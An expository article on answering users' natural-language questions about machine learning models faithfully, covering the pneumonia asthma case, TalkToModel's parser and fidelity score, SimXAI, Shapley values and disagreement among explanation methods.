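# Answering Users' Questions About a Model Both Naturally and Faithfully

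## What it means to answer a question about a model naturally and faithfully

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine learning models understandable to their users. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. For instance, it might estimate a patient's risk from their record. Most methods in the field produce charts, scores or lists of rules. A smaller line of work tries to let people ask a model questions in ordinary words, such as "why did it flag this patient?" or "would the result change if she were younger?" The answers are meant to read well and be true of the model, but no system yet achieves both dependably.

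A well-known model of pneumonia risk, described in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018), illustrates the difficulty. The model adds up 56 components, each of which raises or lowers a patient's estimated risk of dying according to one feature, such as age, or a pair of features. One component lowers the risk for patients with a history of asthma, the reverse of what any physician would expect. The researchers who built the model attribute this to the prompt and aggressive care that asthma patients typically get for lung problems, which the model had no feature to record.

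Suppose a doctor asks why the model rated a nineteen-year-old woman with asthma as low risk. One answer is: "She is young, and although her asthma adds some danger, it is not enough to change the picture." This reads well and most doctors would accept it, but it is false, because in this model her asthma lowered the estimate. Another answer is the complete list of 56 contributions, expressed in log odds (a rescaled probability). Every number in it is correct, but a busy clinician will not find the negative contribution from asthma. The doctor needed something closer to: "The estimate is low mostly because of her age. Her asthma also lowered it, which is the opposite of what medicine would suggest." The difference matters for her care, since Weld and Bansal note that the model would badly underestimate the risk to a previously untreated asthma patient.

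The *explained model* is the model the question is about. The *explanation system* is whatever takes the question and returns an answer. They can be the same program, as when someone asks a chatbot why it gave a certain reply.

### Faithful and plausible

An answer is *faithful* when it accurately describes how the model reaches its outputs, and *plausible* when people find it convincing, whether or not it is true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often conflated these properties or didn't say which one they were measuring, and that this confusion was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

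It is easy to build a system whose explanations are plausible but not necessarily faithful. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce what a person would write, but nothing in its training ties that text to what the explained model did.

Reading an explanation closely doesn't help you decide whether it is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation isn't enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the sensible-looking highlights would steer them towards the correct outputs, even though the highlights have nothing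 to do with how the model works.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation that is simpler than the model leaves something out, so for some inputs it will depart from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and asked for graded measures of how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given neighbourhood of inputs. Graded measures seem right for anyone who has to use these systems, because a doctor can work with an explanation that omits forty tiny contributions, but not with one that reverses the sign of asthma's contribution.

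### Natural

A *natural* answer addresses the question the user asked, in ordinary language, at the user's level, and is consistent with the conversation so far.

Addressing the question is difficult because people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, which they often do not state. Weld and Bansal give the example of someone who asks why an image classifier labelled a picture an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. Pointing to the colour blue is a good answer if the person was wondering why the label was not "chickadee". If they were wondering why it was not "denim trousers", the colour does not help and the answer should mention wings and a beak, though both answers could be faithful.

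An answer can also fail because its level or tone is wrong for the person asking. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a 72-year-old woman whose medication app tells her to discuss an unusual pattern with her doctor. When she asks what she said to cause worry, the app replies with her fatigue frequency, her average blood pressure over 14 days and a medication adherence score of 61%. She reads the reply twice, puts the phone down and never raises it at her appointment. Mathur and Desai call the reply "technically accurate, but conversationally inert". The scenario is a composite that draws on earlier studies of older adults, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

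Naturalness also carries a risk, as another of their scenarios shows. A man planning a weekend trip asks a travel assistant why it recommended a certain place, and the assistant reminds him that he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. The answer is natural, but he cannot tell whether these details shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant used them to justify it afterwards. Because they come from his own conversation, he finds the reason easier to believe and does not question it further.

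Weld and Bansal held that ease of understanding and faithfulness "almost always conflict". No reader could follow a complete trace of a neural network with millions of nodes, and every simplification of it is less faithful. The conflict is real, but how much it matters depends on which details are left out. In the pneumonia case, one short sentence about asthma would have given the doctor most of what they needed.

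### What an answer can draw on

An explanation system needs evidence about the explained model before it can put an explanation into words. The most common kind is a *feature attribution*, a score for how much each input feature contributed to one output. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for computing these scores. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input and collects the model's output for each. It then fits a much simpler model to those results, giving most weight to the copies that resemble the original, and uses the simple model as the explanation. SHAP computes Shapley values, which come from a game theory formula for dividing credit among the members of a team. With LIME especially, the user is looking at a stand-in for the explained model, which may imitate it well near this one patient and badly elsewhere. LIME gives no formal guarantee of a good imitation even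 for this patient.

A *counterfactual* is a changed version of an input, such as the same patient without asthma, that someone runs through the model to see whether the output changes. Counterfactuals suit "what would happen if" questions. Feature attributions and the results of counterfactual tests are both *computed explanations*, meaning the output of an explanation method run on the model being explained, before it is put into words.

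Language models offer two further sources. One is the *self-explanation*, a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an output. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) found that free-text explanations from language models are more plausible than other kinds of explanation but are not guaranteed to be faithful, and that the wording of the prompt can change them. The other is the model's *activations*, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Nobody can read billions of these numbers directly, so some researchers train an activation oracle, which *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes as a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them.

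### What practitioners asked for

People have wanted to question machines about their reasoning since at least the early expert systems, which worked from hand-written rules and could show a trace of the rules behind a conclusion. Weld and Bansal revived the idea for machine learning and called for explanation systems that take follow-up questions. They wrote their sample exchange in English only for illustration and expected a graphical interface to work better. In *Mediators*, Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022) argued for explaining models through conversation and outlined text-based agents that would do this for language-processing models.

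Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, held half-hour interviews with 26 practitioners to find out whether people who use explanations wanted a conversation. Fourteen were doctors who also did research and used models to diagnose disease, and 12 were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used methods like LIME and SHAP in their work. Only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood the inner workings of any other method.

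When the interviewers asked what explanations were missing, 24 of the 26 brought up some form of dialogue on their own. The interviewers put the question directly to the remaining two, and in the end 25 wanted it. Many pictured something like talking to a colleague about a diagnosis. They had fairly definite requirements as well:

| What the dialogue should do | Practitioners who agreed (of 26) |
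|---|---|
| Remove the need to learn and write commands | 24 |
| Describe how accurate the explanation is | 24 |
| Keep the context and allow follow-up questions | 23 |
| Respond in real time | 21 |
| Choose which explanation method to run | 17 |

These numbers measure what people hoped for from a product most had never tried. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes a small comparison in which five people with healthcare backgrounds used both a conversational assistant and a conventional dashboard. All three participants who gave follow-up interviews recommended a tool that combines the two, which suggests a more moderate preference. With samples this small, neither result is strong evidence that conversation is the best format.

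The request for stated accuracy deserves more weight because it arose from tools that the practitioners were already using. It concerns the accuracy of the explanation, which is separate from the accuracy of the prediction. "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" one of them complained, describing a constant worry about relying on wrong explanations and ignoring right ones. Few of them understood the methods, so they could hardly have judged for themselves. Newer techniques have the same problem. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle's answer is a plain sentence that doesn't indicate how certain it is.

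Lakkaraju and colleagues drew five principles for an interactive explanation system from the interviews. The system should match a continuing stream of requests to suitable explanations. Its responses should be informative and put in context. It should reliably indicate how confident it is in each explanation. It should not require users to write code, and it should make the model strictly easier to understand. Finally, it should interpret every question in light of the earlier conversation. Faithfulness comes under confidence rather than being a separate principle, because a system can reliably indicate how far to trust an explanation only if it can check that explanation against the model.

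The same paper's description of the central problem is still a good one. A language model that composes its responses freely can be flexible and sensitive to the conversation, but it is unpredictable, loses track of context, and can produce wrong or even offensive answers. If that is unacceptable, designers may have to use scripted responses, which they can trust because they wrote them. But scripts are laborious, since someone has to write an acceptable response for every type of explanation, including those normally shown as plots, and they may be too rigid for a conversation of several turns. Lakkaraju and colleagues thought an approach between the two was possible but did not develop one. Language models have become far more fluent since 2022, which makes free composition more attractive but also makes its errors harder to notice.

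### From the answer back to the model

When an explanation system puts a computed explanation into words, the truth of the answer depends on whether the words match the computed explanation and whether that explanation matches the model. In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two. They use the term *response-to-tool faithfulness* for the extent to which the answer preserves the computed explanation without adding unsupported claims, and they warn that an answer can be faithful in this sense even when the computed explanation is incomplete or misleading.

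Either the attribution method or the wording can introduce an error even when the other is accurate. Suppose someone builds a diabetes classifier to use only blood glucose, and a user asks why it flagged a certain patient. The method might correctly identify glucose as the only important feature, but the system might then write "mainly her glucose, together with her weight". Or the method might wrongly rank weight first, and the system might accurately report that weight had the highest score, which is still a false answer to the user's question. The user sees a confident sentence in both cases. The errors can also cancel, if the method picks weight and careless wording changes it to glucose, so one true answer is weak evidence that a system works.

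Both breaks occur in practice. *Conversational Explanations* (2025), a study of discussions with people who are not AI experts, gives examples of the break in wording, in which language models make untruthful statements about explanation methods and basic machine learning. The scores may be unaltered while the user misunderstands what they measure. Lakkaraju and colleagues list known weaknesses in the methods themselves. A slight change to the input can greatly alter the explanation. Running a method again on the same input can also give a different result, as can changing its settings, such as the number of altered copies that LIME generates. Methods of the same type also rest on different assumptions and often disagree. Researchers have shown that an adversary can design a model so that LIME and SHAP return misleading explanations of it.

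The link most likely to fail depends on how the system is built. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that runs explanation methods and reports the results through scripted answers. The wording is then about as reliable as the scripts' author made it, and the answer's faithfulness depends almost entirely on the methods. A designer can instead let a language model choose among the same methods and word the results, as in SimXAI. This makes conversation easier, but the wording can again misstate the results. A language model can also report on itself through a self-explanation, or on activations, as an oracle does. These answers aren't based on a computed explanation, so anyone who doubts one has to test it against the model's behaviour or internal workings.

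## Turning a question into a computation on the model

Before an explanation system can gather evidence, it has to turn the user's question into a computation it can run on the model. If a doctor asks whether a younger age would change a patient's result, the system has to find the patient's record, lower the age, run the model again and compare the two outputs. Misreading the question is hard to repair because every later step may run correctly on the wrong question.

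### From a sentence to a command

Slack and colleagues' system, TalkToModel, works with data in tables and with classifiers, models that assign each case to a class such as "diabetes" or "no diabetes". A parser translates the user's sentence into a command in a small query language. The system runs the command and reports the result by filling in a template, a prewritten sentence with blanks.

Suppose someone using a diabetes model asks, "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" The correct translation, or *parse*, is:

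`filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`

The `filter` operation keeps only patients over 35. `topk` then ranks the features by their importance to the model's predictions for those patients and returns the top three. The template lists the group and the features. In a sample conversation about patients over 30, the top two features are glucose and the "pedigree function", a score for family history of diabetes.

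The language has 24 operations, including ones that change a feature's value, fetch predictions, search for counterfactuals, summarise the model's mistakes or define a term. Operations can be combined, so one command can select the men over twenty, lower their glucose by ten and return their new likelihood of diabetes. Slack and colleagues made the commands look like English, with few brackets or commas, because they found that language models translated questions into such commands more accurately.

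The parser is a language model, which needs examples of questions paired with parses. Because collecting these by hand for every new dataset would be impractical, Slack and colleagues wrote 687 paired templates with blanks for details like feature names and numbers. The system fills the blanks from the user's table, which typically yields 20,000 to 40,000 training pairs. It also adds the table's feature names to the grammar of the query language, so if the table contains only age and income, the parser cannot produce a filter on weight.

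A further safeguard, *guided decoding*, constrains the parser while it generates text. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Guided decoding sets that probability to zero for any token the grammar does not allow at that point. Every parse is therefore a command the system can run, though it may be the wrong one.

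### How often the parse is right

To measure this, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions with correct parses for each of three datasets. They paid online workers to reword the questions and discarded the poor rewordings, which left 146 to about 200 question-parse pairs per dataset. A parse counted as correct only if it matched the reference parse exactly. The table gives the results for their best parser, a fine-tuned version of the language model T5 Large.

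| Dataset | All questions | Combinations of operations seen in training | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 76.8% | 84.4% | 51.2% |
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | 66.4% | 76.9% | 24.1% |
| German Credit (loan risk) | 63.5% | 74.6% | 44.6% |

The last column matters most for a system meant for open conversation, because people put requests together in ways that no designer has listed. Its figures are rough because COMPAS had only 29 such questions, of which the parser got seven right. Exact matching may also reject a parse that would have returned the same result. Slack and colleagues published these results in 2022 and used language models from 2021 or earlier, so a current one would very probably do better. The training method also made a large difference. GPT-J, a much larger model that learned the task only from a few examples in its prompt, reached at most 44.7% overall.

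Slack and colleagues then compared the whole system with a popular point-and-click dashboard. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in the field. Each participant answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with each tool. The questions included whether glucose was more important than age for a particular patient and how many people the model had wrongly predicted to have diabetes.

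| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions completed | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: completed answers that were correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning group: questions completed | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning group: completed answers that were correct | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

The healthcare workers got about 79% of the questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, counting uncompleted questions as wrong. Much of the gap came from two questions about the most important features for a single patient, which accounted for nearly half of their mistakes on the dashboard. Participants had to find the right tab, select the patient and rank the features to answer these questions on the dashboard, whereas they could type them into TalkToModel.

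The conversational side of the system failed to resolve only six of more than 1,000 utterances in the study. This is much better than the parsing scores, but participants were given set questions, all of which the system could answer. The study also measured how well people could retrieve a result that the software had computed, so a participant who correctly read off that glucose ranked above age got the mark whether or not that ranking was true of the model. The study provides good evidence of speed and ease of use, but little evidence of faithfulness. The machine learning group may have sensed this. They made no mistakes with TalkToModel, yet only 53.8% of them said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard in future, and one wrote that they would "almost always rather look at the data myself".

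### The range of questions people ask

Designers can only write operations for the user questions they foresee. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) drew up a bank of questions that existing explanation methods could answer, then interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM about what their users wanted to know. The bank has nine categories, only one of which is a plain "why".

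| Category | Example | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What is the sample size of the training data? | A description of the data |
| Output | What kind of output does the system give? | A description of the system |
| Performance | How often does it make mistakes? | Accuracy on test cases |
| How | What is its overall logic? | Feature importance across all cases, or simple rules that imitate the model |
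| Why | Why did this case get this prediction? | Feature attributions, or similar cases |
| Why not | Why did it not get prediction Q? | A counterfactual |
| What if | What would the model predict if this feature changed? | The model's output for the changed input |
| How to be that | What must change to get prediction Q? | A counterfactual |
| How to still be this | How far can this feature move without changing the prediction? | A search over values of the feature |

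The same "why" can also call for different computations, depending on what the user plans to do with the answer. One designer worked on a supply-chain tool that predicts late deliveries. The user can do nothing about a delay caused by weather, but a phone call may help if the cause is something small. A useful answer for this user picks out the causes they can act on rather than the features with the highest scores. Another designer said that natural-resource analysts already reasoned by analogy and would learn more from similar past cases. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) later turned the categories into a guide that maps users' questions to explanation techniques.

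The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the original bank covered 124 of them. Of the remaining 46, Liao and colleagues set aside 22 as specific to one product, such as a request to summarise an article. They sorted the other 24 into five new forms, including requests to explain a machine learning term and questions about other people's results with the system.

Slack and colleagues reported that their query language could express 30 of the 31 core questions in the bank, after excluding those about the system's social setting. This is broad coverage, but the system can parse a question and still not answer it well. For example, one question in the bank is whether the model uses a certain feature at all, which TalkToModel translates into a request for the feature's importance ranking. The reply is fluent and may be correct, but a user who hears that insulin ranks seventh out of eight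 still doesn't know whether the model uses insulin a little or not at all.

### Other kinds of model and finer details

In *INTERROLANG*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues adapted TalkToModel to models that process text. They tested it on a model that detects hate speech, one that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage and one that labels the purpose of each line in a dialogue. One component of the parser identifies the operation, and another picks out details such as case numbers and class names. On questions typed by participants in the user study, the parser matched the reference parse 79% to 84% of the time, with only 110 million parameters (GPT-J has six billion). Feldhus and colleagues still considered recognising what users wanted "far from being solved".

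InterroLang also shows that a system can parse a question correctly and still compute a poor answer. It has an operation for counterfactuals, but the external program that generates them often found no change that flipped the model's prediction. Participants rated only 27% of the counterfactual responses helpful. In a second test, six people, four of them authors, saw explanations and guessed the model's output. They scored 95% with free-text rationales, 91% with word-level attributions and 85% with counterfactuals. However, a separate language model had written the rationales to justify the labels, and a justification tends to reveal the label. High scores for such text are therefore weak evidence that it describes how the explained model works.

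*CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on the details of a request. It provides 1,179 questions with parses, covering 31 operations for text models. It also improves on an earlier two-stage parser, which first asks a language model for the operation and then prompts it again for the details, using examples of that operation only. The improved version adds a check of the result against the expected format. With Llama 3 70B, this method scored 93.8% on the test set, compared with 44.3% for copying the parse of the most similar known question.

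Even in this test, no model, with any parsing method, parsed the request "Top 3 important features for id 3!" exactly right. Some parsers specified LIME, although the user hadn't named a method and the correct entry was "default". Others kept the default but replaced "top 3" with "all". Users can see when they get a longer list than they wanted. The switch to LIME is harder to notice, because the answer will have the right form but may list different features than the default method would.

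### When the wrong question gets an answer

TalkToModel's templates help users catch some parsing errors because they repeat the scope of the computation. If the parser drops "older than thirty-five", the answer will describe all patients, and an attentive user can notice. When the parser chooses the wrong operation, as with the question about whether the model uses insulin, a user needs to know what the ranking measures to spot the problem.

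Pronouns cause another kind of error. TalkToModel has operations that look back for the last filter or action in the conversation, so that "what do you predict for them?" refers to the group under discussion. In InterroLang, "this" picks out the previous case. These rules are predictable, which helps when something goes wrong, but they go by the order of the conversation and ignore meaning. For example, a doctor might ask about patient 33, then ask how accurate the model is for patients over forty, and then ask, "Would it change if she were younger?" A rule that reuses the last filter will lower the age of everyone in the over-forty group and report a percentage, when the doctor meant patient 33. Naming the patient or group in the answer would at least expose the mistake.

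Some questions have no matching operation. Wang and colleagues list five operations that no existing system implemented in 2024, including finding the training examples that most influenced a prediction and making the model unlearn an example. They also note that users often ask about the subject matter itself. In the pneumonia case, a doctor who learns that asthma lowered the estimated risk will want to know why. The likely reason is that asthma patients get prompt care, but that is a fact about hospitals, so no operation on the model will return it. TalkToModel's published list includes an operation that describes what the system can do but none for declining a question. Because guided decoding always produces a valid command, a question that the command language can't express can still get the answer to a different question.

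A stronger parser will make fewer of these mistakes, and in newer systems such as SimXAI a general language model chooses the method. But reading the sentence more accurately doesn't help when the question has several meanings.

### Choosing among explanations by fidelity

For some questions, the computation follows directly from the parse. In the sample conversation about diabetes, a user asks how the predictions for patients over thirty would change if their body mass index rose by ten. The system adds ten to each of these patients' body mass index and runs the model, and the share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. This result is true of the model because it comes from running the model, but it doesn't predict what would happen to real patients.

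A "why" question can't be turned into a computation as directly, because LIME, SHAP and other methods define a feature's contribution differently. Most users can't be expected to pick a method, and most of the practitioners whom Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed wanted the system to decide. TalkToModel does so by computing five attributions for each prediction and comparing their *fidelity*, meaning how well they match the model's behaviour. Four come from LIME, each with a different kernel width, which controls how strongly LIME concentrates on inputs close to the original. The fifth comes from KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

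The reasoning behind the comparison is that if a feature really is important, disturbing it should move the model's output a lot. Slack and colleagues measure the movement with what they call a fudge score:

$$\text{Fudge}(f,x,m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\,f(x)-f(x+\epsilon_n\odot m)\,\right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for patient $x$, and $\epsilon_n$ is a small random disturbance. The list $m$ has a one for each feature to disturb and a zero for each feature to leave alone, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists item by item. The score is the average change in output over $N=10{,}000$ disturbances. To rate an attribution $\phi$, the system disturbs its top feature, then its top two, and so on up to half of the features, and adds up the scores:

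$$\text{Faith}(\phi,f,x,K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{Fudge}(f,x,m_k)$$

where $m_k$ marks the $k$ features with the largest attributions. Suppose, with invented numbers and $K=2$, that one explanation ranks glucose first and body mass index second. Disturbing glucose moves the output by 0.08 on average, and disturbing both moves it by 0.09, for a total of 0.17. Another explanation ranks body mass index first and age second, with movements of 0.02 and 0.03, for a total of 0.05. The system would choose the one with glucose on top. If two candidates come within 0.01 of each other, it prefers the one whose ranking changes less when the input changes slightly.

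Slack and colleagues tested the choice of explanation with a separate measure, how much the model's output changes after disturbing the half of the features that an explanation ranks highest. On the diabetes data, their selected explanations scored 0.107, against 0.083 for SHAP and at most 0.072 for LIME. On German Credit, LIME scored well above SHAP, and the selected explanations scored slightly above LIME. Neither LIME nor SHAP was better on both datasets, which is a good reason to choose case by case. But the test and the selection rule use almost the same criterion, which favors the selected explanations.

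The formula also ignores whether an attribution is positive or negative, because it ranks features only by the size of their attributions. In the pneumonia case, an explanation in which asthma raised the patient's risk would score the same as one in which asthma lowered it by the same amount, so the check would not detect the error that mattered most to the doctor.

### Did income matter?

A very small model shows why no score can determine which method to use. A bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income or collateral (property the bank can take if the borrower doesn't repay). An applicant with both gets the loan and asks, "Did my income matter?"

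One approach is to remove the high income and run the model again. The collateral alone is enough for approval, so the decision doesn't change and income gets a score of 0. Removing only the collateral doesn't change the decision either, so collateral also gets 0. If these scores were shares of credit, they would mean that nothing led to the approval.

Shapley values avoid this by considering each feature in every possible company. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

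$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

In this formula, $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, so the expression in square brackets is the change in output from adding $i$ to $S$. The fraction weights this change by the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all the features are added one at a time in random order.

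For the loan, write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let an absent feature mean low income or no collateral. With neither feature the output is 0, and with income, collateral or both it is 1. Half of the time income arrives first and raises the output from 0 to 1. The other half of the time collateral has already secured the loan and income adds nothing:

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-1)=0.5$$

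The same sum gives collateral 0.5, and income and collateral together account for the whole difference between refusal and approval. A counterfactual search instead finds that the smallest change that turns this approval into a refusal removes both.

| Computation | Result | Answer to "did my income matter?" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove income, keep collateral | No change (0) | "No. The model would have approved the loan without it." |
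| Shapley value, starting from an applicant with neither | 0.5 | "Yes. It accounts for half of the approval." |
| Smallest change that leads to refusal | Both must go | "Only together with your collateral. Losing both would have meant a refusal." |

All three computations are correct, and each sentence matches its computation. An applicant who hears only "no" may think that the model ignores income, while one who hears "half" may worry that they would have been denied the loan if their income had dropped. TalkToModel's fidelity score can't distinguish between these answers. With two features, it perturbs only the top one, and the other keeps the loan approved, so every attribution scores zero.

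A better answer than any of the three is "Your income and your collateral were each enough for approval, so losing only one would have made no difference." To write this, we need the model's output for all four combinations of the two features. German Credit has 20 features, which would give more than a million combinations even if each feature could only be present or absent. Explanation methods for larger models therefore have to summarise, which leaves out the kind of detail that made this answer clear.

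The result also depends on the starting point, or *baseline*. Suppose that half of all applicants have a high income, half have collateral, and the two are independent. The model then approves 75% of applicants. If we measure from that average instead of from an applicant with neither, the Shapley value of income falls from 0.5 to 0.125. Both numbers are correct, but the smaller one is the answer when a user asks what set this applicant apart from the typical one.

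### When methods disagree

Practitioners often encounter these differences. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought raw scores from different methods could not be compared. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. In one participant's example, a past bankruptcy contributed to a loan refusal according to one explanation and counted against the refusal according to another.

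Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these complaints. *Feature agreement* is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* is the share that also have the same rank in both. If one explanation lists income, collateral and age, and another lists collateral, income and job, feature agreement is two thirds and rank agreement is zero. They also used rank correlation, which ranges from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones.

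They applied six methods to several models trained on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank low the features that the other ranked high. Feature agreement was higher, but COMPAS has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. On news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

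Too little computation is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues ran the methods that depend on random samples until the results settled, or with far more samples than earlier work recommended. They also showed disagreeing explanations to about 25 practitioners and asked which one to rely on. In 86% of the responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

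A single explanation method can give different results depending on its settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, a 2026 study of flood detection from radar images, cites earlier work in which researchers covered parts of an image with a grey square to see which parts affected the output. The regions that appeared important changed with the size of the square. LIME's results similarly depend on its kernel width. In the diabetes tests by Slack and colleagues, changing the features LIME ranked as unimportant moved the model's output by 0.032 at a width of 0.25 and by 0.020 at a width of 0.5, so the narrower setting had put more of the influential features in the lower half of the ranking.

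Explanations can also differ between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found that, across 24 datasets, models with identical predictions often had substantially different attributions, especially when one was built from decision trees and the other was linear. Both explanations may be correct, because two models can reach the same outputs in different ways and a faithful explanation should show this. A bank that replaced its model could therefore have to give customers different reasons for the same decisions.

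*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, as they train a model, how much explanation methods disagree about it. Training for more agreement would mean that users see fewer contradictions. But methods can agree and still be wrong, and once a developer has trained for agreement, that agreement is much weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful.

A more promising reply is that many of the methods compute answers to different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, traces much of the disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, how a method changes the input and what it means for a feature to be "present". The loan example depended on these choices. The results of Krishna and colleagues also fit this account. On tables, Gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure how the output responds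 to a small nudge, consistently agreed. So did Gradient\*Input and Integrated Gradients, which measure a feature's contribution relative to a baseline. Most pairs with one method from each group consistently disagreed. For a defendant with no previous crimes, a model's score may be very sensitive to one more crime, while the current count of zero contributes nothing relative to a baseline of zero. Methods from the two groups can therefore disagree about this defendant and both be right.

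If so, part of the remedy is to change how the system parses the question. TalkToModel's language can already express each reading of "did my income matter?", since it has operations to lower the income and predict again, rank the importance of income, or search for a counterfactual. A system could ask the applicant which they meant, or choose one and include the comparison in the answer, for example "compared with an applicant who had neither". Users don't need to know the name of a method for this, as long as they can recognise their own question.

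A more precise question removes only part of the disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties, so designers must give up at least one of them whichever method they choose. Some disagreement is also due to error. If two runs of KernelSHAP use the same model, applicant and baseline, but one gives income 0.5 and the other gives it 0.3, at least one is wrong, because both are estimating the same quantity. The system then needs more samples or a better estimation method, and it should not report either number as settled until it has them.

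## Putting a computed explanation into words

An explanation system has to express its computed result in a sentence, and most users will see only that sentence. Designers can write these sentences in advance, as templates with blanks, or let a language model compose them.

### Templates and free wording

A template such as "With ___ set to ___, the model predicts ___" states the computed result accurately unless its author made a mistake. But systems that use templates usually handle context by fixed rules too, which makes them weak in conversation. In an exchange that Nguyen and colleagues reproduce, a user asks TalkToModel what the prediction would be if a patient's glucose were 50, and then asks, "What if it was 105?" The system leaves glucose at 50, sets body mass index (BMI) to 105 and reports that diabetes is likely. In another case, a user of XAgent, which is also template-based,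 had just learned that the model would refuse a loan. When the user typed "Why?", XAgent replied that it wasn't sure it had understood and asked whether the user had meant one of several other questions.

A language model can usually work out what "it" refers to in a user's question and fit its reply to the question, but the reply is not guaranteed to agree with the result the model received.

### SimXAI

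Nguyen and colleagues built SimXAI to replace the parser, the dialogue rules and the templates with one language model. They used an existing model with eight billion parameters and did not train it further. The model can call tools. It outputs a function's name and inputs, and software runs the function and returns the result.

SimXAI has 11 functions. One returns the prediction for a case, and nine correspond to the nine categories in the question bank of Liao and colleagues, such as "why", "why not" and "what if". The last describes the model itself, including its training, strengths and limitations. A short specification describes when the language model should use each function and what input to supply.

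Each question goes through the same loop:

1. The language model decides whether the question needs a function. If not, it answers from its own knowledge.
2. Otherwise it picks a function and takes the details, such as the patient's number, from the question.
3. If a detail is missing, it searches the earlier conversation, and if that fails, it asks the user.
4. The software runs the function.
5. The language model writes a reply based on the question, the conversation and the function's output.

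In the first step, the language model may wrongly classify a question such as "does age matter to this model?" as needing no function. The user then gets a guess that isn't based on a computed explanation, written in the same confident style as every other reply.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the steps separately.

| What they tested | Number of questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right function, single questions | 462 | 86% |
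| Right function, short conversations | 26 | 88% |
| Right function, long conversations about a sentiment model | 40 | 92.5% |
| Right function, long conversations about a heart-rate model | 31 | 96% |
| Reply preserves the function's output, sentiment | 71 for both models together | 93.6% |
| Reply preserves the function's output, heart rate | (included above) | 91.5% |
| Reply uses earlier turns coherently, sentiment | not given | 90.9% |
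| Reply uses earlier turns coherently, heart rate | not given | 94.7% |

The first four scores measure only whether the language model chose the right function, so a call that explained the wrong patient's prediction would still be counted as correct. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the scores rise in longer conversations because context helps. But the longer tests are small, and GPT-5.1 wrote the long conversations. In some cases its prompt included the 11 specifications, which probably made the questions easier to match.

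The two scores for preserving the output measure response-to-tool faithfulness. For each question, Nguyen and colleagues wrote the correct function output by hand and judged whether the reply was faithful to it. They don't say how the 71 questions divide between the two models. The percentages would fit 44 and 43 correct replies out of 47, but two sets of 47 would make 94 questions, so the number of questions behind each score is unclear. Depending on that number, one more mistake would lower a score by roughly one to four points.

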